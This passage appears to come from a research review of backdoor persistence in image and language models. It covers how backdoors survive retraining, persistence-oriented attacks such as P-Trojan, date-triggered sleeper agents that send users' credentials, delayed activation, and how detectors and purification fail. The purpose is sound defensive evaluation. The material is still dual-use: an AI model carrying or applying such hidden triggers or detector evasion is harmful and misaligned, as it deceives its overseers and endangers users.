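The learning rate affected survivability much more than the amount of training did. Lengthening each update from five passes to 20 shortened survivability only slightly in most cases. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced it to zero, but clean accuracy after 15 updates fell to 91% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues avoided most of this loss by using slanted triangular learning rates. During each update, the rate rises steadily from zero to 0.5 and then falls back to zero, which gives the model time to converge. In most cases, a single update with this schedule brought ASR below 50%, and clean accuracy after all 15 updates was still 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10. The schedule also worked after an attacker had poisoned two or five updates in a row.

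However, a high learning rate can also help an attacker whose poison is in the new data. Souly and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, on 1,000 examples. They needed 90 poisoned examples for an ASR above 80% at the lowest learning rate, but only 20 at a rate 16 times higher. Survivability doesn't capture this risk because the count starts only when poisoning stops. An evaluation of a learning-rate schedule should therefore also measure ASR immediately after a poisoned update.

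### What the convergence theorem covers

Li and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, enough fine-tuning on clean data will remove a backdoor. The proof starts from a poisoned model and considers its distance from the model that fits the clean data best. If the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the poisoned model comes within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean one after

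$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\varepsilon\,\left(\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b\right)}$$

training steps. Here $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_p$ are lower limits on how sharply the losses on clean and poisoned examples curve, and $\gamma_p$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the poisoned loss. If $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_p$ are equal, the number of steps is proportional to the poisoning rate, so doubling the rate doubles the training needed.

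The theorem requires the losses to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so training on clean data leads to the same model wherever it starts. The loss of a deep neural network has many low points, and at some of them the model can classify clean data well and still have a backdoor. This may be why the theorem's prediction about the poisoning rate failed in the experiments, where very heavy poisoning shortened survivability.

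The proof also assumes that the developer fine-tunes on clean data from the original distribution. It does not cover drifting data, so only the experiments support the finding that larger shifts speed up forgetting.

### Why partial forgetting makes detection harder

A backdoor that has partly faded can still be dangerous, but some detectors are more likely to miss it. For each class, Neural Cleanse and a related method, TABOR, search for the smallest change that makes the model assign nearly every image to that class. In a backdoored model, the change for the attacker's class should be unusually small, because the trigger is a shortcut to that class. Both methods measure how unusual the change is with an anomaly index and treat a model with an index above 2 as backdoored.

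Both methods normally require the change to work on 99% of images. If the trigger now works on only 70%, for example, the search has to find a larger change, and the attacker's class no longer stands out. Li and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 models that an attacker had poisoned during initial training. The table gives average anomaly indices over five models.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse, before updates | Neural Cleanse, after one clean update | TABOR, before updates | TABOR, after one clean update |
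|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.13 | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.54 |
| Blend | 3.35 | 1.52 | 3.11 | 2.12 |
| WaNet | 2.44 | 0.87 | 2.01 | 1.45 |

Before any update, both methods detected all three attacks, and clean models had average indices of 1.52 and 1.84. After one update, only TABOR's average for Blend was still above 2.

Trying to remedy this by accepting a change that works on fewer images can make the methods wrongly flag clean models. When Li and colleagues lowered the requirement to 50% of images, clean models had an average index of 2.27 with Neural Cleanse. At 25%, the average was 3.31 with TABOR. Both are above the cut-off. A smaller change is enough to meet a lower requirement even without a backdoor, which may make the differences between classes less reliable.

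Li and colleagues conclude that lowering the requirement doesn't work, but they tested it only on initial models, whose backdoors were still at full strength. With the requirement at 75%, Neural Cleanse distinguished BadNets (3.38) and Blend (2.29) from clean models (1.26), although it missed WaNet. Until someone tests whether this setting finds partly forgotten backdoors, developers have a good reason to scan a model before fine-tuning it, while any backdoor is at its strongest. Detector evaluations should likewise include victim models with a range of ASRs.

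### Why a benchmark needs counts as well as rates

Li and colleagues used a dataset of fixed size, so raising the poisoning rate also raised the number of poisoned images, and the effects of the two on survivability can't be separated in their results. Souly and colleagues did separate rate from number. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, although these made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Keeping the rate at 0.0035% for the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

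The study trained 72 models, with three random seeds for each setting, and measured the attack by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text, and with 250 or 500 poisoned documents the increase was over 200 at every model size. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. For a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80% whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

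A benchmark that compares different years of web data could easily give misleading results if the number of poisoned documents also changes. Suppose one year's crawl has 10 million documents, a later one has 40 million, and the researcher poisons 0.01% of each. The first contains 1,000 poisoned documents and the second 4,000. If the defence does worse on the later crawl, the cause might be the extra poisoned documents rather than any change in the web data.

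Using 1,000 poisoned documents in both years would fix this problem but make detection results harder to compare. A detector that finds all the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents produces about 100 false alarms for each poisoned document in the first crawl and 400 in the second. The ratio rises because poisoned documents are four times rarer in the second crawl, not because the detector is worse. Benchmark results therefore have to include both the number of poisoned documents and their share of the crawl.

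The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on how they are spread through training. Models learn from one batch of examples at a time, and when Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps for the attack to work.

### Poison order and continued clean training

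Souly and colleagues also varied the order of the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were mixed randomly through the data. It mostly failed when they all came first, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, ASR was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

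Poisoned examples at the end of training planted a backdoor if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate was constant. If the rate fell steadily towards zero during training, the same examples had little effect. Twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the beginning of training but not at the end. The reason is less clear, but the clean training seems to have made the model harder to poison. A random train-test split would not reveal any of these differences.

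The backdoor faded more slowly in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Souly and colleagues used three different mixtures of clean and poisoned text to train the language-switching backdoor into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each mixture produced an ASR of nearly 100%. They then trained the models on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. ASR fell at different speeds, and one model's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. The threshold and the length of the test could therefore affect which of these two backdoors has the greater survivability.

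In another test, a nearly finished Pythia model trained on five batches of poisoned text, about 5,000 examples, and then completed its normal training. The attack success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 would therefore lower the rate about as much as going from 10 to 100, so the last part of a backdoor takes a long time to remove.

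The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. This soon stopped, while the real trigger kept working. A defender who searches for a backdoor by trying similar phrases would then be less likely to find it.

The clean text in these Pythia tests came from the model's original training data, so the tests measure the effect of continued training without distribution shift. If Li and colleagues' finding about larger shifts also holds for language models, newer web text might remove the backdoor faster.

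### Backdoors designed to survive retraining

Unlike the studies so far, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) tested attacks designed to make a backdoor last. In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks using a training method meant to preserve what it learned earlier. Some methods limit how much important parts of the model can change, while others replay old examples.

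Guo and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks with two classes each and found that ordinary backdoors from the first task became less effective as the model learned later ones. They conclude that existing attacks are ineffective in continual learning, but with one training method in their experiments, the ordinary attacks still had an average ASR of 73% to 75% over the five tasks.

Their two purpose-built attacks averaged ASRs of 90% and 92% in the same test. One places the backdoor in parts of the network that are important for the first task, because these change little during later training. In a text classifier that learned ten tasks, its ASR was still 85% after the last one. When Guo and colleagues adapted this attack to evade the purification method I-BAU, I-BAU reduced its ASR only from 90% to 88%.

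These attackers have much more power than someone who posts poisoned pages on the web. In one attack, the attacker changes the code that calculates the training loss, and in the other, the attacker controls all training for one task. The results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose attacker could only alter data, and only once. But they show that developers who use code or models from an untrusted source can't rely on clean updates to make a model forget a backdoor.

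Why does clean training remove some backdoors and not others? Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse the effect of a single clean training step. To a first approximation,

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

where $\theta$ is the model's current settings, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L_b$ is the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger works well. The gradients $g_c$ and $g_b$ are the directions in which the clean loss and the backdoor loss rise fastest. If $g_b \cdot g_c$ is negative, a step that improves the model on clean data weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the same step strengthens the backdoor. With a backdoor loss of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.01, a product of −3 would raise the loss to 0.08, and a product of +3 would lower it to 0.02.

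Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, designed the P-Trojan attack around this relationship. It chooses a trigger for which the two gradients point in similar directions. They used film reviews to plant backdoors in small language models, meant to make the models refuse to answer when the trigger appears. They fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, and then on programming and mathematics problems with some clean reviews mixed in. The table compares P-Trojan with BadNets and with BadEdit, which changes a model's weights directly.

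| Model and attack | ASR at the start | ASR after clean reviews | ASR after programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadNets | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, BadNets | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The BadNets results agree with Li and colleagues' findings, but P-Trojan shows no forgetting. Cui and colleagues report a persistence ratio, the final ASR divided by the initial one. On this measure, BadEdit scores about as well as P-Trojan even though it works only half the time, so the ratio should be reported alongside the ASRs. The study also doesn't report the P-Trojan trigger's ASR on a never-poisoned model. Without that control, it's hard to rule out that the optimised trigger would have some effect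 on any model of the same type.

Replaying clean data helped to preserve the backdoor. When Cui and colleagues left the film reviews out of the last stage, P-Trojan's ASR was 67% and accuracy on clean reviews was 81%. When they included the reviews, none of which contained the trigger, ASR was 100% and accuracy was 88%. A developer who replays old data to stop a model from forgetting useful skills could therefore preserve a backdoor by accident.

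### Persistence through language-model post-training

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model in several further stages, together called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses in which one is better, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for results. Each stage uses a different type of data, so a backdoor has to survive several abrupt changes.

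Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor in models that repair software through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the model issued a command that sent a file of passwords to the attacker. The trigger worked every time in the models the attacker supplied.

| Model size (parameters) | ASR after clean supervised fine-tuning | ASR after clean reinforcement learning |
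|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% |

At a threshold of 50%, the backdoor did not survive the first stage in any model. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model still tried to send the passwords in one of five triggered tests. The survivability threshold should therefore reflect how much harm a single success can do.

Reinforcement learning mostly had little effect on the remaining backdoor. In a separate test with the trigger near the start of the task, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%. But each figure comes from only 100 test inputs, so the increase could be due to chance, and Zhan and colleagues don't claim to explain it. The largest model was also badly damaged before post-training began. It solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks before the attacker planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, a drop that a developer would probably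 notice.

Zhan and colleagues strengthened a version of the backdoor before release, and it was more persistent. In the 7-billion-parameter model, its attack success rate was 74% after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. As in Guo and colleagues' study, the attacker controls the model and not just some of its data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies attackers who can only poison pretraining data. The researchers planted backdoors in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and then applied clean post-training. One of their two ways of writing the poison produced a backdoor that survived supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, while the other produced a much weaker one. Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's output, so the trigger alone did not cause it.

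ASR in these models was low after pretraining and rose during clean supervised fine-tuning. The test used a chat format that the models learned only during fine-tuning, so they could not show the behaviour before then. An evaluator who tested only the pretrained model could have concluded that the attack had failed. Survivability would also be misleading, because the ASR starts below the threshold and crosses it later.

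In other experiments, however, further training weakened or deactivated backdoors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave an ASR above 90%, but clean DPO then deactivated the backdoor. Souly and colleagues had a similar result with their language-switching backdoor. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on at least 100 German questions with English answers reduced ASR to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia.

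The conflict may have arisen because the clean data in these two cases trained the model against the attacker's chosen behaviour. The DPO data taught it to give harmless responses, and the German questions taught it to answer in English. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived post-training, while most of those that made the model answer harmful requests did not. Safety training gives a model much practice at refusing harmful requests, but probably little at resisting a phrase that causes gibberish. If this explanation is right, developers can expect post-training to remove backdoors that resemble problems it already targets, but have less reason to expect it to remove a backdoor with an unforeseen purpose.

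## Experiments that change the trigger or the inputs at test time

Retraining weakens a backdoor by changing the model. The attack success rate (ASR) can also change when the model stays the same, because it depends on the test inputs and the trigger added to them. Researchers usually test with the same kind of input and the same trigger as in training, but a model in use receives newer inputs, and an attacker can use a different trigger from the one in the poisoned examples.

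These changes can raise or lower ASR, because the output depends on how strongly the trigger affects the model relative to the rest of the input. Suppose an attacker poisons a model using a yellow patch on daytime photographs. In photographs taken at night, the patch may be too dim to have an effect, which would lower ASR. But if the new photographs show things that the model barely recognises, their normal features will have only a weak influence towards the right answer, so the patch may determine the output more often and raise ASR.

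### New images and new wording

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, measured this effect for ten well-known attacks. They mainly attacked OpenFlamingo, a model that takes images and text and produces text, and the attacker's target answer was "banana". They assumed the attacker has no data like the users' and must build a separate fine-tuning set. To imitate this, they used an image generator to redraw the training images in an expressionist or a realist style, and language models to shorten or lengthen the questions or the answers. They tested the models on ordinary photographs from COCO and Flickr30K, two standard collections of captioned images.

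To summarise the results, they introduced a measure called ASR-G. In effect, it is the ratio

$$\text{ASR-G} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\text{ASR with the shift}}{\text{ASR without the shift}}\right)$$

A value of 1 means the shift didn't weaken the attack, and 0 means the shift stopped it completely. The ratio can't exceed 1, so it doesn't show any rise in ASR.

The table shows ASR on COCO for the six image attacks, with 5% of the training examples poisoned. The no-shift figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published ratios. LowFrequency hides its trigger in the smooth, slowly varying parts of an image, and DualKey uses the victim model to design an image trigger that matches the target text.

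| Attack | No shift | Trained on expressionist images | Trained on realist images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | nearly 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| BadNets | 99% | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| DualKey | 77% | 97.4% | 39.9% |
| LowFrequency | 70% | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| InputAware | 54% | 32.7% | 7.5% |
| WaNet | at least 57% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Even with no defence in use, WaNet almost stopped working and BadNets lost most of its effect. DualKey became stronger with one style and weaker with the other. Clean performance was a poor indicator of these changes. The models' caption scores on untriggered COCO photographs were between about 82 and 84, compared with about 87 without a shift.

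Liang and colleagues conclude that a trigger carries over best when it is conspicuous and doesn't depend on a particular model or kind of image. Blended fits this description, but so does the BadNets patch, which did not carry over. They suggest that the model had not learned to separate the patch from the style of the pictures around it. When they mixed redrawn images with originals in the training data, BadNets kept a high ASR even with 90% of the images redrawn. Apparently, a small share of ordinary photographs was enough for the model to learn to respond to the patch in those too.

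This matters for web data, which mix many styles and sources. Liang and colleagues also trained on 350,000 examples from several sources, including CC3M, and report attack success rates of up to 97% for BadNets and three other attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. Testing a model trained on one narrow source may therefore exaggerate how much a shift weakens a backdoor in a model trained on a web crawl.

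Changing the text had milder effects. When the training questions were longer or shorter than the test questions, an attack that rewrites the style of the question weakened most. Triggers made of unusual symbols remained effective, probably because such symbols are rare in ordinary text. Changing the length of the training *answers* generally raised ASR. For several attacks, it also weakened the match between output and image more on clean inputs than on triggered ones. That fits the idea that the trigger competes with the image for influence over the output, since the trigger has less to overcome when the model relies less on the image.

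Results also depended on the victim model. An attack that Liang and colleagues designed to withstand shifts had an ASR-G of 1.00 on OpenFlamingo and on Otter, a similar model, but at most 0.17 on Blip-2.

Li, Li and colleagues (2020) had earlier found almost no drop in ASR on unfamiliar images. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, they hid a short string of text in each poisoned image as faint noise, in a pattern that differed from image to image. They poisoned one model that sorts ImageNet photographs into 200 classes and another that recognises 100 people's faces. On ordinary test images, ASR was 99.5% for the ImageNet model and 100% for the face model. They then added triggers to 1,000 COCO photographs and to 1,000 images made of random pixels. On both sets, ASR was 100% for the ImageNet model and 99.9% for the face model.

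Those results are hard to interpret without a control. A picture of random pixels has no correct label, but a face model still has to classify it as one of 100 people. If the model classified every such picture as the same person, and that person was the attacker's target, ASR would be 100% even without a trigger. The researchers ruled out a similar problem for their ordinary test images by showing that models trained without poison almost never predicted the target class. Their main results include no such check for the COCO photographs or the random pixels.

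The same attack was much more sensitive to a change in the trigger. Adding the noise made for one ImageNet photograph to another reduced ASR from 99.5% to 23.3%. For faces, ASR fell only to 98.1%, which the researchers think may be because faces resemble one another. A single test of "generalisation" can miss a weakness, because a backdoor may work on new images but fail with a mismatched trigger.

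### Triggers that differ from the poisoned examples

Later work varied the trigger more systematically. According to Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues found that changing a trigger's size or opacity between training and use affected both the attack's success and its detection. Feng and colleagues went further. They poisoned image classifiers with one faint trigger and tested them with a family of triggers that appeared nowhere in the training data. They call the loss in ASR the trigger generalisation gap:

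$$\text{TGG} = \max(0,\; \text{ASR}_A - \text{ASR}_F)$$

Here $\text{ASR}_A$ is the ASR for the training trigger and $\text{ASR}_F$ is the average ASR over the unseen triggers. Like ASR-G, this measure counts a rise in ASR as no change.

The experiments covered five datasets, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K, with five model designs and poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5%. In all 75 combinations, the unseen triggers had an average ASR of at least 90%, and the gap was never more than 5.4 percentage points. Most of the older attacks tested in the same way lost more.

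However, the attacker used a substitute model to select unseen triggers expected to produce nearly the same internal representations as the training trigger, rather than choosing them at random. The next table shows how much this selection mattered for CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Trigger used in the test | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| The training trigger | 99.5% |
| Unseen, generated to match its representation | 97.1% |
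| Unseen, random, kept only if the representation matched | 93.5% |
| Unseen, random, from the same range of patterns | 75.0% |
| Unseen, from outside that range | 10.1% |

The 10.1% may mean that the last group had no effect, if the test included images from the target class. However, Feng and colleagues define ASR without such images.

They also derived a condition under which an unseen trigger is certain to work on nearly all images. Take the centre of the representations of all images that carry the training trigger. Let $\gamma$ be the target class's lead over the next-highest class at that point, and let $\rho$ be the distance from it within which nearly all images with the new trigger fall. If no class score can change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the new trigger works whenever

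$$2L\rho < \gamma$$

The condition includes a factor of 2 because the target's score may fall by $L\rho$ while a rival's rises by the same amount. For example, with a lead of 6 and $L = 1$, the trigger works if $\rho$ is below 3. Because the condition depends on distances between representations rather than pixels, two triggers that look different to a person can both work, and a trigger that looks almost right can fail. Testers can't calculate the condition directly from the paper, though, because Feng and colleagues use $L$ only to interpret their results and don't estimate its value.

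ASR for the unseen triggers stayed high after flipping, added noise, JPEG compression, resizing and changes in brightness. This suggests that a backdoor of this kind would still work after a website routinely recompressed the images, although other attacks may be more fragile.

Feng and colleagues found that three detectors, IBD-PSC, SCALE-UP and Beatrix, did little better than chance. STRIP, which perturbs each input, gave heavily overlapping scores for clean and triggered images. Three defences that change the model's representations (DBD, SSL-Cleanse and FST) generally reduced ASR more than methods that clean each input before the model receives it, but often with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Some of the detectors may have failed partly because the triggers were faint, so these results don't show how much the change of trigger contributed.

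A defence can also appear to succeed because the tester tried only the training trigger. If a filter blocks every input that contains that trigger, the measured ASR is zero, but an attacker who switches to an unseen trigger may still succeed almost every time.

Text triggers often seem to be narrower. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger was a reference to one numbered section of an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but a test of 42 candidate phrases showed that the pattern was narrower. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with a particular deployment marker. A search found phrases close in meaning to the trigger,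 such as "deploy", but none of them set off the backdoor. A tester with only an approximate version of a text trigger could therefore measure an ASR of zero on a model whose backdoor works perfectly.

### Triggers that depend on the date

An attacker can also make the date part of the trigger. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) gives several examples, including Sleeper Agents, which are language models that switch between harmless and malicious behaviour depending on the year stated in the prompt.

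In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor of this kind into models that carry out software tasks by issuing commands. They generated about 9,000 conversations and made two versions of each. The version that stated a year before 2026 contained only the requested commands, while the version that stated 2026 also contained a command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker.

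They then tested six poisoned models on 1,000 new requests, once with an earlier year and once with 2026. The models issued the malicious command for 99.6% to 99.9% of requests when the stated year was 2026, and for 0% to 0.6% of the same requests when it was earlier. As a control, the researchers trained models on the harmless versions alone. These models never issued the command, whichever year the request stated, so the date did not cause the behaviour by itself.

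A tester who used only requests dated before 2026 would have found at most six malicious commands in 1,000, and none from one of the models. Clean accuracy would not have raised suspicion either, because the poisoned models issued the correct command slightly more often than the control models.

How closely the misbehaviour was tied to the date depended on the mix of training data. In a separate series of 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and harmless examples. When poisoned examples did not outnumber harmless ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of requests with earlier dates. When poisoned examples did outnumber harmless ones, only 7 of 27 such models stayed within that limit. An attacker who uses too many poisoned examples may therefore reveal the backdoor before the trigger date. This is less likely in a web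 crawl, where harmless examples vastly outnumber poisoned ones.

A tester who suspects a date trigger can easily change the stated year, but a trigger that consists of events is harder to test for. According to Pallakonda and colleagues, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, built backdoors that respond to news headlines from after the model's training cut-off. No such real headlines exist when the developer collects the training data, so a test set split at random from those data can't activate the backdoor, however large the set is. The tester could measure normal accuracy but would have no triggered inputs to calculate an ASR from.

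A time-based split would contain such headlines, but the tester could still misread the result. The tester would count the later headlines as clean inputs because nobody has added anything to them. The backdoor would then appear as a fall in clean accuracy on recent data, which also happens when an ordinary classifier becomes outdated, as the Android malware classifiers did. A never-poisoned twin can help separate the two causes. If the tester runs both models on the same later headlines, both should lose accuracy because their training data are old, but only the victim model should show the attacker's chosen behaviour. Without a twin, the tester can at least examine the errors. A merely outdated model should make varied mistakes, whereas a backdoored model may keep giving the same unexpected output.

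### Delayed activation

Some backdoors depend on how many times the trigger has already appeared. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a counter to BERT, a language model they used to classify text. The counter records how many inputs have contained the trigger, and the model behaves almost normally until the count reaches a threshold, which they set at 500. Before that point, only a few isolated attacks succeeded, all after the 400th trigger. Afterwards, ASR rose to nearly 100%.

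The measured ASR therefore depends on the length of the test. If the attack never works on the first 500 triggered inputs and always works after that, a test with $n$ triggered inputs gives

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\max(0,\; n - 500)}{n}$$

That gives an ASR of 0% for 400 inputs, 29% for 700 and 90% for 5,000, with the same model and trigger. In the actual experiments, Ding and colleagues report 0% with 100 or 400 triggered examples and 99.2% with 3,000. They recommend calculating a separate ASR for inputs that arrive after activation, but testers can do this only if they know when activation happens.

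Reloading the model also resets the counter to zero by default. A tester who ran 5,000 triggered inputs in batches of 400, and reloaded the model before each batch, would never reach the threshold. Testers checking for delayed activation should keep one copy of the model running and report ASR by the order in which inputs arrive, as well as overall.

Ding and colleagues also tried four defences on a dataset of hateful and offensive posts. ASR after activation fell from 99.2% to between 96.9% and 97.9%. But their attacker changes the model's structure, which someone who only publishes poisoned web pages cannot do. They acknowledge that careful manual inspection of the model might reveal the added counter. The backdoor also counts triggers rather than days, so a heavily used model could reach the threshold within hours and a rarely used one might never reach it.

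The delay would let an attacker use a common word as the trigger. In an ordinary backdoor, this would immediately ruin the model's normal performance and expose the attack. Ding and colleagues point out that clean accuracy and ASR are no longer meaningful when nearly every clean test input already contains the trigger. They used rare character strings in their experiments so they could measure ASR, so the common-word version remains untested.

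### Separating the effect of a defence from the effect of a shift

If a tester applies a defence and then measures ASR on new kinds of input, a low result may be due to the defence, the shift or both. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, BadNets had an ASR of about 99% without a shift and 14.3% when the training images were in the realist style. Suppose a tester purifies the model trained on realist images and measures 10% on the same photographs. The defence would appear to have removed nearly the whole backdoor if the tester compared this result with 99%, but it lowered ASR by only about four points, from 14.3%. The tester can find this out only by running the undefended model on the same shifted inputs with the same trigger.

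A shift can also make a useful defence look weak. DualKey's ASR rose from about 77% to 97.4% when the training images were expressionist. If a defence then lowered it to 70%, it would seem to have removed only about 7 points compared with the original figure, although it had removed about 27.

Testers should also run the undefended model on the shifted inputs without the trigger, to measure how often it puts them in the target class anyway. The random-pixel test needed this check. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prepared a comparison like this simply by removing the trigger from each attacked prompt, so the clean and attacked sets covered the same topics in the same words. Testers can also give the triggered inputs to a matching model that was never poisoned, to see whether the trigger can fool a model that has no backdoor.

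If the undefended model's ASR on the shifted inputs is already close to zero, as it was for WaNet, the test provides no evidence about the defence's effect on ASR. Reporting the result as a success would credit the defence with a low ASR that the shift caused, and averaging it with other results would make the defence look better as the data moved further from the attacker's. The tester should report the undefended ASR and repeat the test with an attack that still works on the new inputs, such as Blended.

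## Experiments that change what the defender has seen

Defenders build and calibrate their methods with material they already have, such as clean images or models they know to be clean or backdoored. A model trained later may differ from that material, and the defence can then fail even if the attacker uses an old trigger on familiar inputs.

Three failures can let a backdoor through. A detector's threshold may no longer fit the models it tests, a method may work against only one family of attacks, or purification may hide a backdoor without removing it. Each failure needs a different remedy, so an evaluation has to include experiments that distinguish them.

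### Training intensity and detection

Researchers usually test detectors on models they have backdoored using ordinary training settings. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) changed those settings in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* to see whether three detectors could still find the backdoors.

Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion, as Neural Cleanse does for images. For each possible target label, they search for a piece of text $t$ that minimises

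$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y):\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}}\left[\,\ell\big(M(x \oplus t),\; y_{\text{target}}\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is a clean text with true label $y$, $x \oplus t$ is the same text with $t$ added, and $M$ is the model. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model confidently gives the target label. If the search finds a text with a low loss, that text may be a trigger.

The third detector is a meta classifier, which learns from examples of whole models. Yan and colleagues trained 100 models, half of them backdoored, and recorded statistics about the weights in each layer, such as the average and the maximum. They then trained a classifier on the statistics from most of these models to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

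As a baseline, they ran the detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, a US government programme that tests backdoor detection. Half of the classifiers had backdoors.

| Detector | Clean models judged correctly | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta classifier | 100% | 69% |

They then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa, using one dataset of film reviews and one of hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained the models at three levels of intensity.

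| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | End of training | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When ASR reached 70% | 74–91% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When ASR reached 70% | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data | 75–100% |

Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% in every case, so it gave no hint of how the attacker had trained the model.

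In 12 of the 18 comparisons across two datasets, three triggers and three detectors, conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. In the most extreme case, on the hate-speech data, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training evaded DBS and the meta classifier better, while conservative training evaded PICCOLO better.

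Detection also depended on the dataset. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored TrojAI models but almost none of the moderately trained film-review models, although both groups classify sentiment.

To explain why the detectors failed, Yan and colleagues examined models with a sentence trigger. The loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 in the conservatively trained model, compared with about 0.6 after moderate training, so a search that reached the exact trigger would probably not flag it. The aggressively trained model responded to the exact trigger but not to similar text, so a search could not reach the trigger through gradual improvements. Aggressive training also changed the weights so much that the models no longer resembled those used to train the meta classifier.

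An attacker who only posts poisoned pages on the web can't choose a developer's learning rate or number of training passes, but developers change both from one model to the next. A detector calibrated on last year's models could therefore miss a backdoor this year even if the attacker didn't try to evade it. The experiment doesn't show how likely this is for web-scale models, because it used one small language model and poisoning rates far above those that matter on the web.

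### Separating a bad threshold from a lost signal

Yan and colleagues report the share of backdoored models that each detector caught in their own experiments, but this doesn't show whether a different threshold would have caught more.

Suppose a detector scores clean models from 1 to 3 and backdoored models from 5 to 7, and flags any model that scores above 4. The next year, a new training recipe raises every score by 4. Clean models now score from 5 to 7 and backdoored ones from 9 to 11, so the detector flags every model. The AUC is still 100%, because every backdoored model scores higher than every clean one. The defender can fix this by moving the threshold to 8, and can choose that value using recent clean models, without examples of recent attacks.

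A tester can identify a bad threshold by measuring the AUC on the later models along with the error rates at the old threshold. If the error rates are high, a high AUC means that the threshold is wrong, while an AUC near 50% means that the detector has lost its signal and no threshold will help.

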